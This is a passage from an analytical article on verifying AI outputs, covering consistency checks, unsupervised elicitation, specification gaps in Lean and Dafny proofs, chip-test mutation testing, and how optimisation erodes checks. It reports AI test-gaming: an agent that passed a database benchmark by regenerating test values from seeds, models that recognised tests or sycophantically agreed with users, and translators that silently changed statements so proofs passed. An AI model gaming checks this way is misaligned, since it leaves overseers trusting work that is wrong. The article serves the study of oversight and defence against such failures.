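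Average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores. Andrews and Sarkar also measured consistency on forecasts for single days two, five and ten years ahead, whose accuracy can't be checked yet.

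The consistency of the answers depends heavily on how the questions are asked. Adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning, made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent, and some remarks raised the trader's profit about tenfold. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one prompt reduced the profit almost to the level of rounding error. A model that sees all the questions together can make its answers fit one another without knowing any more about the stock. An overseer should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions.

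Checking everything at once takes little computation only for small groups of questions, because the optimisation program needs a separate entry for every outcome the questions can distinguish. Four days with four ranges each have 256 outcomes, but 30 unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a billion. For larger groups, an overseer has to test selected rules instead.

### Consistent but wrong

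A forecaster that always answers 50% never breaks the rule about opposites, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, and its answer doesn't change with the wording of the question. But if three candidates are standing for one office, it gives each of them a 50% chance. Any two of those forecasts could both be right if the third candidate had no chance, but all three add up to 150%. A trader who sells a $1 bet on each candidate at those odds receives $1.50 and pays out at most $1. As with the three price comparisons, checking the answers in pairs misses the conflict.

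A forecaster that knows nothing about the election can also pass this check by giving each of the three candidates a one-in-three chance, as can one that gives 98% to a candidate nobody supports and 1% to each of the others. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. In chess, a program that rated every position as a draw would satisfy all four rules used on Leela, and a system that refused bail to everyone would never favour a suspect with a worse record.

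An overseer would soon notice that these systems are useless. They would find it harder to notice a system that gives the answers a well-informed person would, even when it has better information. Suppose a model has evidence that a popular medical treatment doesn't work, but repeats most doctors' view that it does. Its answers about recovery rates, side effects and costs are also those that would follow if the treatment worked, so they agree with one another and with what the overseer already believes. A consistency check can catch this only where the common view contradicts itself.

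### Searching for truth by its consistency

Researchers have also tried to use consistency to obtain true answers from a model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues looked for truth in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small classifier called a probe reads the activations for each text and gives it a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the first and *p*⁻ for the second. Training then minimises

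(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Training uses no labels showing which answers are correct. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth is consistent in this way and that few other features in a language model are likely to be.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can have the same structure. For example, let *h* be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes both terms zero, and so does a probe built the same way from any other yes-or-no feature. Ten unrelated questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 consistent sets of answers, in which each question and its opposite get opposite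 answers, but only one set is entirely true.

The proof doesn't show which feature a probe will learn in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added a randomly chosen sentence to film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative. The sentence said that Alice thought the review was positive, or that she thought it was negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review itself. When the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" instead, many probes learned to distinguish those two words. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble separating a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it simulates.

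*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) adds a second requirement, that the model can predict each label from the others. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that meets this requirement and contains few contradictions. The score is *U* = α*P* − *I*, where *P* is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others, *I* is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between them.

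One of their examples has two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the second is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four sets of labels are consistent. Two of these are hard to predict because they favour honest behaviour in one pair and dishonest behaviour in the other. Of the other two, the model gives a higher probability to the set that favours honesty and correct code, because it has learned from its training text what people mean by "harmless".

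The method worked well on several tasks. Models trained on the resulting labels judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. At guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, the method reached about 80% accuracy, while people reached 60%. Removing the logical rules made results only moderately worse on questions about common misconceptions. The rules were essential for comparing chatbot answers, because without them the search almost always gave every example the same label.

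Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method had to fail. They ranked poems as better if they mentioned the sun, but didn't tell the model. The method did no better than guessing, because consistency cannot reveal a preference that the model has no information about. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, where they prove that such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates well the process that produces correct answers. The search for coherence brings out knowledge that the model gained from its training text.

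*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on base models from 2024, in cases where something other than truth stands out more. The methods include contrast-consistent search and a related method that needs less computation than internal coherence maximisation. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. An overseer who uses such a method because nobody knows the right answers would have no way of noticing these errors.

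### Training models to agree with themselves

Developers can also train a model directly to give consistent answers to related questions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. Ordinary training, they say, scores each answer separately, so it cannot penalise a model for changing its answer to please a user. They acknowledge that a model could also avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that it says almost nothing, and recommend combining consistency with other training goals.

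*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. Some cheated on their tasks, for example by writing code that recognised the tests. Others were sycophantic and confirmed a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The best methods reduced cheating in about 80% of runs. But sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and it increased more often than it fell.

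Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes unstable behaviour and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. For example, a model that nearly always agrees with the user is already very stable in that respect. Their further experiments complicate this explanation, because much of the reduction in cheating also occurred when they trained each model on its own answers without selecting the consistent ones.

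Known answers can help to choose among the many sets of answers that are consistent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes small models trained with a penalty for any profit a trader could make from their answers and a reward for matching known truth values. The models became consistent and answered more factual questions correctly than a control group. Part of the improvement on opposites came from the known answers, since the opposite of a true statement must be false.

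Training on outcomes alone can improve consistency too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained on forecasting questions with known outcomes. On the checks by Paleka and colleagues, the trader's profit fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the rule for "A and B". However, the model became less consistent on the rule about opposites, the simplest of the ten.

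## The gap between the checked statement and the intended one

A kernel checks every step of a formal proof, but the proof establishes only the statement given to the machine. If that statement differs from the one the overseer intended (a specification gap), a wrong output can pass even when the checker works perfectly.

Suppose an overseer wants a program that finds the largest number in a list. Given 5, 3 and 7, it should return 7. Each specification in this table has a different fault and accepts a wrong answer:

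| Fault | What the specification requires | Wrong answer it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement | The result is in the list, and no number in the list is smaller | 3 |
| Empty statement | The result equals itself | Any number |
| Missing requirement | No number in the list is larger than the result | 8 |
| Lesser result | If the list has two numbers, the result is the larger one | Any number, because this list has three |

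Mathematical statements can have the same faults. Kevin Buzzard's post on Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false. It states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Excluding only the case where all three are zero would not be enough, because 0³ + 5³ = 5³. A correct version has to require *a* and *b* to be positive:

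```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → n > 2 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Lean can accept a false statement as well-formed, but no proof of it can pass the kernel. People therefore tend to discover a mistake that makes a theorem false when they try to prove it. If the mistake leaves the statement true, a proof can pass without revealing the mistake. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, about ten formal proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026, calls such a theorem "true and off target".

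A translation can turn a false claim into a true one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from FaithformBench, a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. One model received the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The model's translation made *x* a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, "if *P* then *Q*" is true whenever *P* is impossible, so Lean can prove the translated step, and could still prove it if any other number replaced 51.

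All the specially trained translators in that test made silent corrections of this kind, and those best at translating correct statements made the most. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose graduate-level statements compiled in Lean 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on advice from an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that results without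 a formal proof might contain errors.

Buzzard counts 290 papers with Lean code, 40% of the total. (His Xena post also gives the share as around 45%, which would be about 325 papers, so one of the figures must be slightly off.) By 12 November, three papers in OpenAI's collection had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. The kernel would have rejected a wrong sign in a formal proof. Three retractions among more than 400 papers don't give a reliable error rate, though, because mathematicians had had only five weeks to read them.

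For about 38 of the 290 papers, the Lean code doesn't state the main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI said only that the code went with the paper, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formal proofs were finished. An overseer who assumed that every paper with Lean code had its main theorem proved in Lean would be wrong about roughly one paper in eight.

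For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically compared the formal theorem with the written one, although Buzzard had no reason to expect mismatches. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes claims that Lean has checked, but he regards believing them as an appeal to authority and holds that mathematicians don't know a result until they have studied it and convinced themselves. This is a reason for mathematicians to keep reading proofs, but it matters less to an overseer who only has to decide whether the theorem is true.

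### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state because Lean's library already defines whole numbers and powers. Other theorems, such as the classification of finite simple groups, need much more preparation. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and all finite groups are built from the finite simple groups. The classification lists these as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

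In 2026 the company Axiom announced that its AI system had proved the classification in Lean. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

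Buzzard considers the proof by Axiom's system by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group instead, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could pass. This reasoning doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it lets in extra groups, because the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be weaker than intended but still true.

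A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, lacks even this support because it has no proof. The statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

### Whether Lean checked the written proof

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper and in Lean. The Lean version proves the theorem that solutions of the equations can blow up, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that it does. They dispute whether Lean also checked the argument in the paper.

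A small example shows how the checked statement and the intended one can differ. For *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, the claim is that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT-6 a proof based on the factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. This factorization is wrong, since it equals −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. ChatGPT-6 used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Lean's acceptance showed that the theorem is true, but the user's proof was still wrong. A model that has to produce something Lean accepts will naturally repair or replace a faulty argument.

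In OpenAI's paper, one lemma uses *m* + 4 derivatives of a function to bound *m* derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, because its proof uses a different infinite sum. The extra derivative is available in the Lean proof, since the function it starts from has derivatives of every order. But anyone who applied the paper's lemma to a function with only *m* + 4 derivatives would be relying on something Lean never checked. The Lean code also differs from the paper in both the formula and the derivation of a bound involving pressure.

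Bastounis and colleagues found these mismatches by slow manual comparison and do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. When they told ChatGPT-6 that they suspected a mistranslation in each passage, it described the difference in under four minutes, so models may make such comparisons much faster. OpenAI describes its repository's contents as formalisations of "the results presented in" the papers, which arguably commits it to formalising the theorems but not the written arguments. Lorica (2026) points out in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that a different argument in Lean can still establish that a theorem is true, provided someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one.

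### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation of mathematical prose is "harder than any computational problem". In their example, a textbook author chooses a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients and defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

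The algebra is trivial, but *n* may not exist. If the polynomial is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, every *n* has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0, so there is no smallest *n* without one. Then *r* has no value, and the remark is meaningless. A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse to translate the remark.

No program can notice it in every case. A theorem from 1970, later refined, lets us turn any computer program into a polynomial equation in nine unknowns that has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program eventually stops on input *n*. The number in the textbook then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a machine that could tell whether a program stops on a particular input could not decide this in general. It could try one input after another, but if the program stopped on all of them, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues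 construct ever harder versions, without limit, by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a translator that must give a definite, correct answer for every possible text. A translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell" avoids the problem, and Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy one must sometimes do this. The textbook's author faces the same difficulty and should show that *n* exists before using it. A careful translator could choose a Lean definition that requires a proof of existence, so a gap in the textbook would appear as a missing proof. The result therefore gives little information about how often a translator would fail on ordinary texts.

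The example does reveal a practical danger. Lean's usual function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets *n* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean accepts the remark without any warning. Lean similarly defines 1/0 as 0.

Experience with real textbooks is better evidence that translation is difficult. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. Lean users who examined the results objected. One, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book in which Meta reported 56% of the target statements as done, and could not find a single one without a fatal error. Another found that the only results proved in the algebraic geometry folder were already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI models.

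### Verified programs with little to verify

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer states what a piece of code must achieve in an `ensures` clause. The verifier then tries to prove that the code achieves it for every input. This program passes:

```
predicate GoodMax(nums: seq<int>, result: int) { result >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures GoodMax(nums, result)
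{
  result := 0;
}
```

The program is supposed to find the largest number in a list, but it always returns 0. It passes because `GoodMax` only requires a result that isn't negative. Without the `ensures` line, the verifier would still prove that the program stops, but nothing about its answer.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, divide failures of verified code into three kinds, which they call failure surfaces. The verifier may reject the proof, the proof may not refer to the specification at all, or the specification may not capture what the user wanted. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny for three sets of Python exercises, with a prompt from an earlier study, and examined what the verifier had accepted:

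| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any `ensures` clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a clause that refers to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The worked example in the prompt had no `ensures` clause, which is probably why the model seldom wrote one. It listed the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes are true during verification and tests only when the program runs. An overseer would therefore have learned almost nothing about the programs' answers from a headline figure of 99.1% verified.

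Vempaty and colleagues emphasise the roughly fortyfold drop from the second row to the last, but the third row is a fairer measure. A clause requiring the result to be twice the input is useful, yet it fails their stricter criterion because it doesn't mention a definition from the specification file. `GoodMax` meets that criterion although it specifies almost nothing. Programs without a useful specification weren't necessarily wrong. On HumanEval, 92.6% passed the standard tests, and 77.4% passed a more demanding set.

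Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification, and used it to produce programs in Rust. On one set of problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests, and the figures don't show which.

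That left 1,316 programs in the second set with a complete proof and a perfect test score. Only 535 of them (41%) passed four further checks, some of which examine the specification itself. One of these, Post2Exe, turns the specification into a small program and runs it on known right and wrong answers. For the list 5, 3, 7, a good specification must accept 7 and reject 0, but `GoodMax` accepts both. So even a correct program with a valid proof can have a specification that a wrong program would also satisfy.

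The gap can also arise when a model writes a separate description of an existing program and proves things about the description. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original paper on Raft, the method Etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

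### A database that didn't store its data

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a name, or key, and returns it on request. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote key-value stores from scratch and kept revising them to make them faster. After about twelve rounds without progress, one store suddenly became about six times as fast and still passed every correctness test.

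The jump surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that retrieves values. The agent had worked out that the benchmark generated each test value with a formula from the key and a small starting number called a seed. Its database kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on each request. Every answer matched the benchmark's saved value, but the database had stored none of the values. In a sample specification from the paper, the database has to hold 250 million values of 100 bytes each with 8 gigabytes of memory. The values take up 25 gigabytes, whereas the seeds would take up 4.

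Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, attribute the failure to two gaps. The requirement gap arises when the written requirements don't fully capture what people want. In this case, nobody had written that the database must store whatever values its users supply. The model gap is the difference between the conditions people assume and those the program will meet. Here, real users' values don't follow a formula. In their view, a formal proof would close neither gap, because it can only show that the program meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

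A proof might still have caught this particular trick. The sample specification requires that reading a key return the last value saved under it. If that applies to every possible value, the database breaks the rule as soon as someone saves a value the formula wouldn't produce, so no proof could pass. The tests missed the fault because all their values came from the formula. A property-based test with arbitrary values would probably have found it within a few runs. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend values with hidden randomness, along with tests that restart the database or put its memory under pressure.

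The specification alone can determine whether a shortcut is a fault. In another run, the keys were consecutive whole numbers, and the agent used each number directly as a position in memory. This was very fast but would have failed with names or widely spaced numbers as keys. Liu and colleagues say that if users will have consecutive keys, the right response is to write this into the specification, which makes the shortcut a legitimate design choice.

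### Ways to narrow the gap

An overseer can check a short statement by reading it. For the Fermat proof, they need to read only the one-line theorem and the definitions it uses, not the 13 million lines of proof. Buzzard says that any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake about zero.

Trusted libraries keep statements short. Human experts check the definitions in Mathlib carefully, and many other theorems depend on them, so a mistake has many chances to be noticed. If Mathlib contained the sporadic groups, readers of the classification theorem would have far fewer new lines to check. But a wrong definition in the library would change the meaning of every theorem that uses it, leaving valid proofs of statements that nobody intended. Bastounis and colleagues warn that such an error could undermine all later results.

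When definitions are too long to read with confidence, an overseer can ask for sanity theorems, which are simple facts that must follow if the definitions are right. A definition of "prime number" should allow a proof that 7 is prime and 1 is not. If a theorem has conditions, the overseer can ask for a proof that at least one object satisfies all of them. A theorem about a natural number *x* with 3ˣ = 5 would fail this test because no such number exists. If a statement may be too weak, the overseer can ask whether known special cases follow from it. Lean can check all these proofs, so people have to read only the facts being proved.

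Examples that a program's specification must accept or reject help test whether it matches what was intended. A specification of sorting should accept 1, 2, 3 as the sorted version of 3, 1, 2 and reject 1, 2, 2. The examples it must reject matter most, because even a specification that requires nothing accepts every correct answer. But someone has to think of the examples, and a model that misinterpreted the task may supply examples with the same error. Asking another model to judge the specification is not a full substitute either. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which model judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that models had written.

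A machine can also compare two independent translations of the same text. Krentsel and colleagues mention research that tests whether such translations are logically equivalent. If they aren't, at least one is wrong or the text is ambiguous. But if both statements have been proved, equivalence doesn't show that they mean the same thing, because any two proved theorems imply each other. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator that turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Lean can prove both, so they would pass a simple equivalence test. The comparison therefore has to derive each statement from the other without using a separate proof of either.

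*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) sets a broader standard, under which one claim must follow from another in the translation exactly when it does in the original. Translating "odd" as "prime" would fail this test once the word was used in another sentence, such as "the sum of two odd numbers is even", which is false for primes because 2 + 3 = 5. But a translator with limited time can check only some of these consequences.

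A missing requirement that nobody thought of is the hardest fault to find, because there is nothing to compare the specification against. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes that a system list a specification's ambiguities and contradictions before a person approves it. But even a careful reader can approve an incomplete specification. Liu and colleagues specified a memory budget of 8 gigabytes and received a database that used all 8 before it had done any work. It ran out of memory within 30 seconds of starting the test. The researchers had assumed that any sensible design would leave some memory free. When they made this an explicit requirement, the same agent left about 15% unused.

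## What a passed check is worth, and how optimisation erodes it

For most outputs nobody can write a complete specification, so the overseer relies on checks that miss some faults. How far they can trust an accepted output then depends on three numbers. Let *f* be the share of outputs that are faulty before the check, *c* the share of faulty outputs that the check rejects, and *a* the share of correct outputs that it rejects by mistake. Faulty outputs that pass make up *f*(1 − *c*) of the total, and correct outputs that pass make up (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*). The chance that an accepted output is faulty is therefore

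*f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)].

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are faulty, and a check catches 70% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones. The check passes 60 faulty outputs and 784 correct ones, so 7.1% of the 844 outputs the overseer accepts are faulty.

The value of a passed check depends on how often the producer's outputs are faulty. If half of them are faulty before the check, 23% of the accepted ones are faulty too. If only 2% are, 0.6% of the accepted ones are faulty. False alarms hardly affect these results. A true invariant, which raises no false alarms, would leave 7.0% of accepted outputs faulty instead of 7.1%, though it would save the overseer from investigating 16 correct outputs.

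An overseer who knows *c* and *a* can also calculate *f* from the pass rate *P*, because *f* = (1 − *a* − *P*)/(*c* − *a*). Here 84.4% of outputs pass, so *f* is 0.136/0.68, or 20%. This method doesn't require anyone to judge individual outputs, but the estimate is badly wrong if *c* changes without the overseer noticing.

### Checks that miss the same faults

Three independent checks like this one let through 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the faulty outputs, which is about 5 of the 200. They also pass 753 of the 800 correct ones, so 0.7% of the accepted outputs are faulty. But if all three checks reject exactly the same outputs, the faulty share stays at 7.1%.

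Most sets of checks fall in between. Suppose 20 of the 200 faulty outputs have a fault that none of the checks can detect, and each check independently catches seven in nine of the other 180, so each still catches 70% overall. Together, the three checks let through about 22 faulty outputs, and 2.8% of the accepted outputs are faulty, four times the share with fully independent checks. Adding more checks with the same blind spot would not catch the 20 undetectable ones.

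Checks can share a blind spot because one person wrote them all, or because their authors relied on the same mistaken assumption. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect this problem to be worse when AI agents do the work. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, and models trained against the same reward model inherit its biases.

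Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all ten would be wrong in about one case out of ten billion. If all ten relied on one assumption that had a 10% chance of being false, they would all fail together in one case out of ten. They add that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do, much as three price comparisons can conflict even when every two of them are consistent.

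### Planting faults to measure misses

Overseers rarely know how many real faults a set of outputs contains, so they cannot count the misses directly. They can, however, plant faults and count how many a check finds. Programmers call this mutation testing. They take a correct program, make one small change, and run the checks on the altered copy, which they call a mutant. Take this function, which returns the larger of two numbers:

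```
def larger(x, y):
    if x > y:
        return x
    return y
```

In a function that returns the larger of two numbers, changing `>` to `<` makes it return the smaller one. A check that the result is one of the two inputs misses this fault, while a check that neither input exceeds the result catches it. Changing `>` to `>=` makes no difference, because if the numbers are equal it doesn't matter which one the function returns. Such a change is called an equivalent mutant, and counting it as a miss would make the check look worse than it is.

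The estimate is also imprecise if there are too few mutants. If a check rejects 28 of 40, its catch rate is probably between 55% and 82%. With the other numbers from the first example unchanged, between about 4% and 10% of accepted outputs would be faulty.

Chip designers describe circuits in code and test them in simulation, and several recent studies have evaluated these tests by planting faults in the code. *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written chip designs, accepts a task only if its test program rejects at least 95% of the mutants, which are the versions with planted faults. The researchers also submitted a test program that passes every design. It scored 0%, so mutation testing also exposes a check that tests nothing.

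Other test programs do much worse. *VeriBugBench* (2026) measured how often the test inputs made a planted fault visible in the output. If a fault isn't visible there, no check of the output can catch it. The average was 36% per project with the original test programs and 40% with improved ones. One original program for a block of memory wrote to and read from the same address 100 times, so the repeats could reveal little new. Some of the planted changes may have been equivalent mutants, which don't affect the output for any input, and these would lower both averages.

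*ChipArc* (2026) measured how often the official tests of two benchmarks reject mutants that behave differently from the original design. ChipBench's tests rejected 93% and CVDP's rejected 74%. Six of CVDP's tests would pass any design. Of 448 AI-generated designs that had passed CVDP's tests, at least 31 (7%) were wrong. The true number may be higher, because where the researchers had no second design to compare with, they at most reran the official test with different random inputs.

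One of the 31 was a stopwatch that passed its single official run by luck but failed on 21 of 40 sets of random inputs. It would have passed all of ten runs with fresh inputs less than once in a thousand attempts, so repeating the test would have caught it with almost no extra effort.

### Chip bugs that pass every test

In *Verify the Verifier* (November 2026), Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues looked for bugs that a mature set of tests misses. They used GPT-4o mini to insert 564 single-line bugs into four designs from OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips, and then ran OpenTitan's own tests. Of the altered designs, 241 passed every test. The share that passed ranged from 19% for a random-number generator to 83% for a controller that sends data to other chips.

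These tests compare a design's outputs with a reference model's predictions, but only where somebody programmed a comparison. One of the four designs produces regular pulses, and its test program discards any pulse whose period differs from the expected one. Pulses with a period changed by a bug are therefore never compared with the model's predictions, and the design passes.

The researchers excluded many of the 241 designs because they were duplicates, behaved exactly like the original, or differed from it only in situations the tests never produced. They also excluded designs they could not analyse. The remaining 68 were candidate escapes, which passed every test even though their outputs during the tests differed from the original's. A candidate is not necessarily a bug, because the change may break no written requirement.

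To confirm candidates, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the documentation and a record of all the signals during the passing tests, but not the design's code. The model listed behaviour that seemed to contradict the documentation, then turned each finding into an assertion that a formal verification tool could test. A bug counted as confirmed if the tool found inputs that made the altered design break the assertion and proved that the original never breaks it. The assertion's precondition also had to be possible to meet, since otherwise the assertion would hold trivially.

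The method confirmed 41 of the 68. Assertions the model wrote from only the documentation and signal names, without the record of what the design had done, exposed 11. Similarly, models reviewing code in Anthropic's bug study found far more bugs once they knew which invariant to examine.

Of 167 assertions that reached the verification tool, 71 identified a planted bug and 86 also failed on the original design. The researchers could discard those 86 automatically because they had the original. A real project has no bug-free copy, so an engineer would have to examine each failed assertion. Some of that work would be useful, since many of the 86 described requirements in OpenTitan's documentation that the original design does not follow.

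The model missed 13 of the 68 changes. Its reports on those designs mostly described contradictions that were already in the original. Several of the missed changes removed a behaviour, such as an alert that should sound. When Litvak planted errors in psychology papers, the errors that every system missed were also omissions.

Planted bugs measure how well a check catches bugs like them, so none of these numbers is a miss rate for real chip bugs. A language model planted these bugs, each affected only one line, and the researchers ran every test with one set of random inputs, though OpenTitan normally uses more.

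### When the producer adapts to the check

Optimisation pressure is training or selection that favours outputs that pass a check, whether or not they are correct. It can change the faults a producer makes, and a catch rate measured before that change no longer applies.

Retrying alone can create such pressure. Suppose a model cannot do 20% of its tasks, and each faulty attempt has an independent 30% chance of passing. If the model may try ten times, it gets a faulty answer accepted on 97% of those tasks, and almost 20% of all accepted outputs are faulty. The planning studies also allowed up to ten attempts, but retries did no harm there as long as the validator caught every fault.

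Training can have a more lasting effect. Suppose that 150 of the 200 faulty outputs have conspicuous faults, which the check catches 90% of the time, and 50 have hidden faults, which it catches 10% of the time. The overall catch rate is 70%, as before. The check lets through 15 outputs with conspicuous faults and 45 with hidden ones, so the share of hidden faults rises from a quarter of all faulty outputs to three quarters of those the overseer accepts.

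A developer who rewards the model for passing therefore strongly discourages conspicuous faults but barely discourages hidden ones. In a bad case, the model still produces 200 faulty outputs per thousand, but now all their faults are hidden. The check lets through 180 of them along with 784 correct outputs, so 18.7% of the accepted outputs are faulty, even though the pass rate has risen from 84% to 96%.

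An overseer who still assumed the old catch rate of 70% would calculate from the new pass rate that only 2.4% of outputs were faulty before the check and 0.7% after it. The true figure after the check is more than 25 times as high.

Training can also make a passed check more reliable. If it eliminates the conspicuous faults and leaves the 50 hidden ones as they were, the pass rate rises to 98% and the share of accepted outputs that are faulty falls to 4.6%. The pass rate rises by similar amounts in both cases, so the overseer can't use it to tell them apart.

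Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument about human reviewers of AI-written research. Training on human feedback makes research look right to the people who judge it. But human judgement is systematically flawed on some tasks, so approval does not show that the work is correct. The remaining errors will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and further training could make them harder to spot. This can happen without any agent intending to deceive.

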